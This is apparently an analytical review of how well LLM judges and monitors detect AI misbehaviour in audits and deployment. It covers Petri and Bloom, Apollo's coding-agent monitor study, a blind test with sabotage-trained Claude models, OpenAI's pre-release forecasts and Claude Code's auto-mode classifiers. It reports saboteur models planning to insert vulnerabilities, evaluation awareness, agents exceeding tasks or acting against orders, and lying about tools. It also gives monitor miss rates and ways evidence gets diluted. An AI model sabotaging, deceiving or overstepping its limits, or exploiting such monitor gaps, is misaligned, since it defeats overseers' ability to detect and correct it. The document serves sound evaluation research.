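The ratings also covered only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged. These were 72 of the 352, and the rater skipped seven of them because they were in languages the rater could not assess. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used the human ratings to compare ordinary and more realistic audits, they treated unflagged transcripts as showing no awareness. They could have tested this assumption with little work by reading a random 60 of the 280 unflagged transcripts. If none of the 60 had shown awareness, the researchers could have been 95% confident that the judges had missed fewer than about 5%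 of the 280, or 14 transcripts.

The judges could also see more of some targets' reasoning than others'. Claude Sonnet 4.6's transcripts always contained readable reasoning and Opus 4.8's contained summaries, while transcripts from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes had neither. If a target's reasoning mentions that a scenario looks like a test, the judge can score this only when the reasoning is visible. A comparison between developers may therefore partly measure how much reasoning each one reveals.

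*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of agents that do more than their users asked, gave each behaviour its own judge. A person then checked ten transcripts per judge, including three the judge had passed, without seeing the verdicts. One judge agreed with the person on seven of ten, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from 40% to 89%. The paper attributes the disagreement to the person misreading the rubric. That may be correct, but if disagreements count as human mistakes, the check can't reveal much about the judge.

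#### Rating one transcript or choosing between two

Changing the task can help as much as changing the rubric. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate how realistic transcripts were, one at a time. The model sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

Showing the judge an audit alongside a real session and asking which was the test gave smoother results. With default Petri, the judge mistook the audit for the real session in 4.6% of pairs. This rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code. However, one transcript in every pair is a test, so the method has a built-in prevalence of 50%. It can show that one set of audits is more realistic than another, but not how well a judge would spot a test among ordinary sessions.

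### Bloom and behaviours named in advance

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate tool for measuring a problem once an auditor has found it. A researcher specifies a single behaviour, and language models generate scenarios, run the conversations and score them. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more out of 10. Because the judge scores one specified behaviour, this is category-specific judging, which was the easier of the two tasks in the experiments that withheld the category list.

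Gupta and colleagues finished revising the judge's instructions before they labelled 40 transcripts by hand, so they could not have tuned the instructions to those labels. Among 11 judge models, Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most strongly with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. These two models probably did best partly because the researchers had refined the prompts by studying their mistakes. A tuned prompt may therefore need retuning for a new judge model.

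With 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. The transcripts cover 12 behaviours, so each behaviour has only three or four, far too few to show how well the judge handles it.

In another test, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to display ten unusual behaviours and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom gave clearly higher scores to the instructed models than to ordinary ones for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so the judge was right not to give the instructed model a clearly higher score.

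This test is good evidence that Bloom can detect a large difference between two models, but weaker evidence that its individual verdicts are accurate. A judge that wrongly flagged 20% of harmless conversations would still separate the models if it flagged 80% of harmful ones.

### Sixteen judges and one severity scale

Judges also monitor coding agents as they work. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 models for this purpose. It appears on a product page and recommends models partly on price.

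Apollo, an AI safety organisation, used a language model to insert failures into records of real coding sessions, producing 2,904 trajectories. The failures were exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions and a broad group of security problems. Each judge received the whole trajectory, the type of failure to look for, and a rubric for scoring severity from 1 to 10.

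Apollo's study measures how well the judges order trajectories by severity and how far their scores are from a reference score. Claude Opus 4.8 was best at ordering, with a correlation of 0.90. GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error, 0.9 points. Deletions were the easiest failures to score for nearly every judge, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most. Apollo postponed its yes-or-no results, so the study has no false positive or false negative rates to compare with those of other judges.

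The judges differed systematically in severity, with Gemini 2.5 Flash tending to score high and the Claude models low. In one of Apollo's two examples, an agent told to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline and altered live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a file and correctly noted that such tokens are public by design.

| Judge | Production pipeline | Public token |
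|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If a score of 7 triggers an alert, none of the Claude models flags the altered production data, and GPT-5.5 also flags the harmless token. Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but rated it minor because the pipeline ran without errors. Two examples are too few to rank the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro handles both well, but Apollo advises against using it as the only judge.

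An operator can compensate for a consistently lenient judge by lowering the threshold. Opus 4.8, for example, needs a threshold of 5 to catch the production failure. But choosing that threshold requires labelled examples, and a threshold that suits one judge will be wrong for its replacement.

The reference scores also come from language models. Apollo built a more elaborate pipeline, told it which failure each trajectory contained, and adjusted it until it agreed with staff in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. A judge can therefore score well by sharing the pipeline's biases, and Apollo calls this circularity its most important caveat. Models from the same developer do share biases. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 agreed with each other (0.93) more closely than any judge agreed with the reference, and the errors of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.76.

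Averaging judges from different developers helped more than running one judge repeatedly. The best trio, with one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reached a correlation of 0.92, but Apollo used the same data to choose the trio and to test it.

Judges from different developers can still give similar scores. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which used Petri-style scoring, scores from GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 correlated at 0.88 to 0.92 with each other, but only 0.60 to 0.73 with those from MiniMax M2.5. Without human labels, we can't tell whether the first two were right or made the same mistakes.

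### A blind test with three saboteurs

The most direct test of an auditing tool is to hide a problem in a model and see whether an auditor finds it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train these versions to avoid detection. They used two harmless versions as controls.

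Petri ran with the settings of a real pre-release audit and produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs among five models. He classified all five correctly. He was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs and gave each harmless model less than a 50% chance of being one.

Petri's average scores and written summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge almost always scored individual acts of sabotage by the other two correctly, but combining thousands of transcripts obscured this evidence. For example, a saboteur that scored 10 on ten transcripts and averaged 2 on the other 2,090 would have an overall average of 2.04, almost the same as a model that never sabotages anything.

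Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Many of the incriminating ones had scored high for "unprompted bizarre behavior", a broad dimension that doesn't mention sabotage. This is encouraging for open-ended auditing, because a judge can flag a transcript even without a dimension for the specific problem.

The test was still not an open-ended audit, because Petri's list already had a dimension for unprompted sabotage of Anthropic and Bowman knew he was looking for saboteurs. The harmless versions made his task harder in one respect, since they misbehaved more than released Claude models do. All three saboteurs would have stood out from the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 by their average scores alone.

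Anthropic had earlier run a blind game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The game was closer to a search for an unknown problem, but it tested much more than an LLM judge because the teams could use methods such as analysing the training data.

### Why rarity is less of a problem in an audit

A judge reading ordinary traffic has low precision when the behaviour is rare. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by creating situations that elicit the behaviour. Two of the three saboteurs clearly sabotaged fewer than 1% of responses in ordinary coding sessions from Claude users, but Petri still elicited several unmistakable examples from each.

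A person then reads the transcripts with the highest scores, so false alarms cost time without affecting the conclusion. At three minutes per transcript, Bowman could have read 40 in his two hours, or about 2% of the total. If 1% of the transcripts had contained sabotage, 40 chosen at random would have included at least one only a third of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^40 = 0.33

Sorting by score makes such a short review worthwhile. An auditor also needs only a few convincing cases. One saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". A transcript like that is strong evidence even if the judge raised many false alarms elsewhere.

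This is the best argument for these tools, and I found nothing in the validation studies that refutes it. It explains how a judge with a mediocre correlation can still be useful. But it applies only to finding a behaviour, not to showing that the behaviour is absent or measuring how common it is.

### Transcripts nobody reads

Reviewers who read the highest-scoring transcripts first catch the judge's false alarms but not its misses, which have low scores. Anthropic warns that Petri's judge may miss subtle misbehaviour. Reviewers can look for misses by also reading a random sample of low-scoring transcripts, but this leaves less time for the transcripts most likely to contain misbehaviour.

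A judge can only score behaviour that the audit brings out. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities into Anthropic's code, but Bowman's audit did not include this test. The choice of auditor model also matters. In one of Bloom's experiments, the planted and ordinary models differed by only 1 point when GPT-5 was the auditor, compared with about 6 points for other auditors. GPT-5 had barely brought out the planted behaviour, so even a perfect judge would have reported a low score.

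### Elicited rates and real ones

An audit measures how often a target misbehaves in situations that someone chose for that purpose. Anthropic states that its audits look for the most concerning actions a model might take, and not for how likely the opportunity is in practice. The rate in real use depends on both:

real rate = sum over situations of (how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it)

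If a model misbehaves in 30% of audits built around a situation that arises in one of every 100,000 conversations, that situation adds three cases per million conversations to the real rate. An operator who knows only the 30% figure can infer almost nothing about how many cases to expect.

Even comparisons between models depend on the situations used in the audit. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, the "concerning" score rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5.

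In one pair of audits, GPT-5.5 played a monitoring system at a power station. In the ordinary audit, it found falsified emissions reports, learned that another was due within the hour, and alerted the regulator against orders. In the realistic version, no permit limit had been exceeded and the plant manager was available, so GPT-5.5 raised the issue internally. Sonnet 4.6 changed in the other direction, refusing blunt harmful requests but often going along when the harm came up gradually in routine work.

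A lower score can also mean the target missed its chance to misbehave. The edits in Petri 2.0 placed such opportunities later in the conversation, among ordinary material, and some targets missed them. A judge that scores only what the target did would give the same low score to a model that missed the opportunity and to one that noticed it and declined.

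## Measurements on deployed systems

To find out how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, a developer has to run judges on real conversations, where nobody knows the prevalence or the correct labels in advance.

OpenAI uses judges to label a model's replies both before and after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take users' conversations with the previous model, remove the last reply from each and have the new model write another. Judges label the new replies, and the share they flag is the forecast for the released model. After release, the same judges label the new model's replies to real users.

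### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study tracks 20 categories, each with its own judge prompt for GPT-5 Thinking. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine cover misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results. For the misalignment categories, the judge also reads the model's private reasoning, which it needs because "fabricated facts" means presenting something as true after reasoning that it isn't.

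Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking on 6 March 2026, around the time of its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. The outcomes come from about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations between days 7 and 21 after the release. The sample excludes business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

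These are some of the results, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
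| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The simplest alternative forecast assumes no change from the previous model. The simulation beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on the registered score (p = 0.66), which measures how unlikely the real counts would be under each forecast. Common categories dominate that score. Excluding the category for fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better total, while excluding the one for lying about tools would have greatly widened the no-change forecast's lead.

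The simulation did better in categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, winning 8 of 11. Developers can't use that result directly because nobody knows before the release which rates will change.

OpenAI's usual tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less common in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the difficult prompts. Among the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 and the difficult prompts were right in 7.

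Results on the difficult prompts also don't show how often a model produces harmful content in real use. GPT-5.4 produced harassment in response to 21% of these prompts but in only 0.06% of real replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic.

### What a low flag rate reveals

The flagged share of real traffic sets a ceiling on a judge's false positive rate (FPR), even without human labels. False flags can't outnumber all flags, so

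FPR ≤ flagged share / (1 − true rate)

When the behaviour is rare, a judge's maximum possible false positive rate (FPR) is almost exactly the share of replies it flags. The self-harm judge flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, so its FPR on this traffic was at most about 0.004%, far below GPT-4.1's FPR of 10% on the planted behaviours. Even together, OpenAI's 20 judges flagged at most 1.4% of all replies.

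This is the best evidence so far that judges can run on ordinary traffic without overwhelming their operators with false alarms. The main reason is probably that most conversations fall clearly outside all the categories. A stronger judge model and narrower definitions may also have helped.

The ceiling still leaves precision unknown. Of the 3.7 flagged replies per 100,000, 3.5 could be real cases of self-harm assistance, or only 0.2. The same problem affects any published rate this low. According to MedBound Times' *Over a Million ChatGPT Users Discuss Suicide Each Week, Reveals OpenAI Report*, OpenAI has estimated that roughly 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and cautioned that the figure may change with its methods and categories. A false positive rate of 0.025% would account for half of that estimate.

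Williams and colleagues reused judges that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. They acknowledge that the judges may be imperfect but give no error rates. One person could check the self-harm judge's precision in an afternoon, because it flagged only about 26 replies in the whole sample, although reading users' conversations about self-harm raises privacy questions. Finding the replies it missed would be much harder, because it would mean searching the other 700,000.

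Williams and colleagues could check one judge in the study against known answers. They asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test or real use. It recognised at least 98.9% of the conversations from traditional tests, but it also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. At these rates, if 1% of the conversations in a mixed collection were tests, only about 16% of those it labelled as tests would actually be tests.

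### When the forecast and the outcome share a judge

A forecast can match the rate measured after release even when both are wrong. Suppose a judge catches only one in four cases of a behaviour that occurs in 40 of every 100,000 replies. If the simulation is accurate, the judge flags 10 per 100,000 both before and after release, so the forecast looks perfect even though the real rate is four times as high.

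False alarms can hide a bad forecast. Suppose a judge catches every real case but wrongly flags 30 replies per 100,000. If the simulation produces 5 real cases per 100,000 replies and the released model produces 15, the judge flags 35 and 45. The forecast is off by a factor of 3 but appears to be off by a factor of only 1.3. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. That figure measures how well the simulation predicts the judges' verdicts on the released model, and human labels would be needed to measure how accurate those verdicts are.

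The judge also comes from the same family as the models it grades. If GPT-5 is as lenient with OpenAI's models here as it was in the Petri pilot, comparing forecasts with outcomes wouldn't reveal this, because the leniency would affect both. Labeling a few thousand of the same replies with another developer's model would help test for this.

### Searching for a twenty-first category

None of the 20 categories covers unrequested product recommendations, so the judges would not flag the Brightwell sachets. Williams and colleagues therefore also ran an automated search for new kinds of misalignment, on both the simulated and the real conversations. If the search finds one and a separate review approves it, they write a judge for it and count how often it occurs. This is similar to building a category list from the outputs.

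The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. From this they conclude that no new type of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of the sample, or one in 35,000. The threshold comes from requiring a very high chance that a type appears at least ten times:

P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000) ≤ 0.05 / 10

The 0.05 is the accepted risk of error, divided among up to ten possible new types. A type at the threshold would occur 20 times on average.

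The calculation accounts only for bad luck in sampling. It assumes that the search finds every new type that appears at least ten times, which is what an auditor would want to test. Without a category list, o3 missed all the planted vague answers, and a larger sample would not have helped. If the search similarly fails to recognise a type of behaviour, that behaviour could be common and still go unnoticed.

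The evidence that the search works comes from a single case, called calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. A later run on simulated conversations showed that the search would have revealed this behaviour before release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, since the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI says the search covered only misaligned behaviour, not new kinds of harmful content, and doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

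Few safety benchmarks look for risks outside a predefined list. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. They classed 170 as testing only risks defined in advance and two as looking for entirely unforeseen ones.

### A daily measurement with human checks

Pinterest's system has a narrower task and much better checks. For over a year, Dobi and colleagues have used it to estimate every day what share of views goes to posts that break a given policy. The posts come from users rather than a target model, and the policy is a fixed written text.

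The system starts with a weighted random sample. A post's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

where the risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The constant gives posts with a score of zero a chance of selection too. In the estimate, each post then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the risk scores affect the precision of the result without biasing it. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as samples weighted by views alone. If violations make up 0.1% of views, 1,000 sampled posts would contain 6 to 11 violations instead of one, which makes it much easier to measure how many the judge misses.

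A multimodal model labels the sample, 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy. Because false alarms distort low rates most, Dobi and colleagues tune the prompt to minimise the FPR while keeping recall above a set level. In one policy area, GPT-5.4 had 10 points higher recall and a 5 points higher FPR when it received the complete policy document than in the other configuration they tested. With a true rate of 1%, the extra recall would add 0.1 points to the measured rate, and the extra false alarms would add about 5. These error rates come from a test set, which probably contains more difficult cases than ordinary traffic.

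#### The continuing need for human labels

Before a measurement goes live, its results must be close enough to those from a majority vote of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people label a random subset of the sample every day, and the team periodically retests the judge on new examples labelled by policy experts. When the measured rate jumps, the system relabels the same posts and experts review the most influential ones before anyone accepts the change as real.

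Changing the judge model can change the measured violation rate even when the content stays the same. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 points above a single human reviewer's, while Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points below. Switching from Gemini to Claude would look like a sudden fall in violations. Pinterest therefore uses fixed model versions where it can and tests every update.

Dobi and colleagues put the cost of a machine label at about 5% of a human one. They don't publish how many human labels the checks require, but the number could be large, judging by their rule for correcting the measured rate. They normally report that rate uncorrected, and correct it for the judge's errors once the false positive rate (FPR) exceeds about a tenth of it. For a measured rate of 0.1%, they would correct it if the FPR exceeded about 0.01%. Confirming with 95% confidence that the FPR is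 below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless posts with no false alarms.

Pinterest does not disclose its absolute rates, so outsiders can check the method but not the results. The method also depends on a settled policy. It measures known kinds of violation very well, but it includes no step for finding harms that the policy leaves out.

### Reading what nobody flagged

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied users' abuse of models. They analysed 1.5 million user messages from 2023, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Visitors to the site provoke models more than ordinary users do, so the abuse rates they found don't apply to deployed products in general.

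Two lightweight filters, a list of hostile word patterns and OpenAI's moderation classifier, first screened the messages and together flagged 5% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged a sample of the flagged messages and confirmed only about 40% of the word-pattern flags. The confirmed share ranged from 82% for attempts to override the model's rules to 1% for identity-based hate. Correcting for such errors lowered the estimated rate of mistreatment aimed at the assistant from 3.0% to 0.9% of messages.

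Since the correction depends on the judge, one of the researchers relabelled 107 of the items without seeing its verdicts. The researcher and the judge agreed on 99. In six of the eight disagreements, the researcher applied the label more readily than the judge. The check covered only one of the eight word-pattern categories, profanity. The judge also saw at most 600 characters of each message, and in 13% of the word-pattern sample, the words that had triggered the flag were outside the part it saw.

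They also read 29 messages that neither filter had flagged, a step that Ahlqvist and colleagues left out when checking Petri's judge. Four of the 29 (14%, 95% confidence interval 5.5% to 31%) were cases of mistreatment.

That small check changes the picture more than the 107 labels do. If the 29 messages are typical, even the low end of the interval means about 78,000 missed messages, more than the 74,000 that the filters flagged. The misses are the filters' fault, since the judge never saw these messages. In any system of this kind,

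overall recall = filter recall × judge recall on what the filter passes on

A judge that makes no mistakes can't raise the first factor. Reading 300 unflagged messages instead of 29 would have taken perhaps a day and narrowed the interval to roughly 10% to 18%.

For rarer behaviour, a plain random sample would contain too few misses, but Pinterest's weighted sampling could help. An evaluator could sample more heavily from items that scored just below the flagging threshold and reweight the results afterwards, as long as every item keeps some chance of selection. This would not help much with behaviour that the filter scores as perfectly harmless.

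### Monitors for coding agents

AI developers also use judges to monitor coding agents. OpenAI did this for tens of millions of its own employees' coding sessions over five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations raised a moderate alert, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation raised one at the highest level. That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, so false alarms at this level must be very rare.

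OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, along with others they had not. This is some evidence of good recall. If employees had reported 20 cases at random, catching all of them would imply a recall of at least 86% with 95% confidence. But people report what they notice, and a monitor is likely to flag the same things. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Subtle sabotage that both the employee and the monitor missed would not lower the recall estimated from employee reports.

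Anthropic has published misses as well as false alarms for a judge that controls its coding agent, Claude Code. In "auto mode", as Anthropic explains, classifiers built on language models approve or block the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. They are meant to stop an overeager agent from, for example, deleting remote branches of a project after misreading an instruction. gu-log (2026) reports these error rates from Anthropic:

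| Test | First stage | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full system raises far fewer false alarms but misses more than twice as many real cases. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, precision rises from 1% to 17%. This trade-off may be sensible for a tool that interrupts people at work but would be poor for an auditor searching for rare sabotage.

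The miss rate is three times as high on the real cases as on the synthetic ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets involve different kinds of misbehaviour, but it is a reason to distrust recall figures that come only from synthetic examples. The 17% miss rate on real cases comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Somebody had already noticed these cases, so the miss rate for unnoticed ones may be higher.

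Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* compares auto mode with the manual review it replaces. In tests that included 1,053 paid participants and an analysis of real sessions, auto mode did at least as well on every measure. This is a fair standard for deciding whether to use the tool, but a judge could meet it without being accurate, because users who approve dozens of actions an hour may not read them carefully.

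### Can outsiders repeat the measurements?

Because only the developer has its users' conversations, Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. They had three GPT-5 models write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

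Outsiders also can't read the models' private reasoning. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside auditor could therefore make a rough forecast for a new model, but would need the developer's help to check whether it was right.

Yu and colleagues propose a cheaper estimate that requires no new replies:

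estimated rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests in one benchmark, and such requests make up about 0.05% of WildChat. Multiplying that share by the 2.2% not refused gives about one harmful reply per 100,000 requests. This estimate counts every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful and assumes that real requests are as hard to handle as the benchmark's. The choice of prompts can change the result greatly. OpenAI's figure for harassment was 21% on difficult prompts and 0.06% in actual use.
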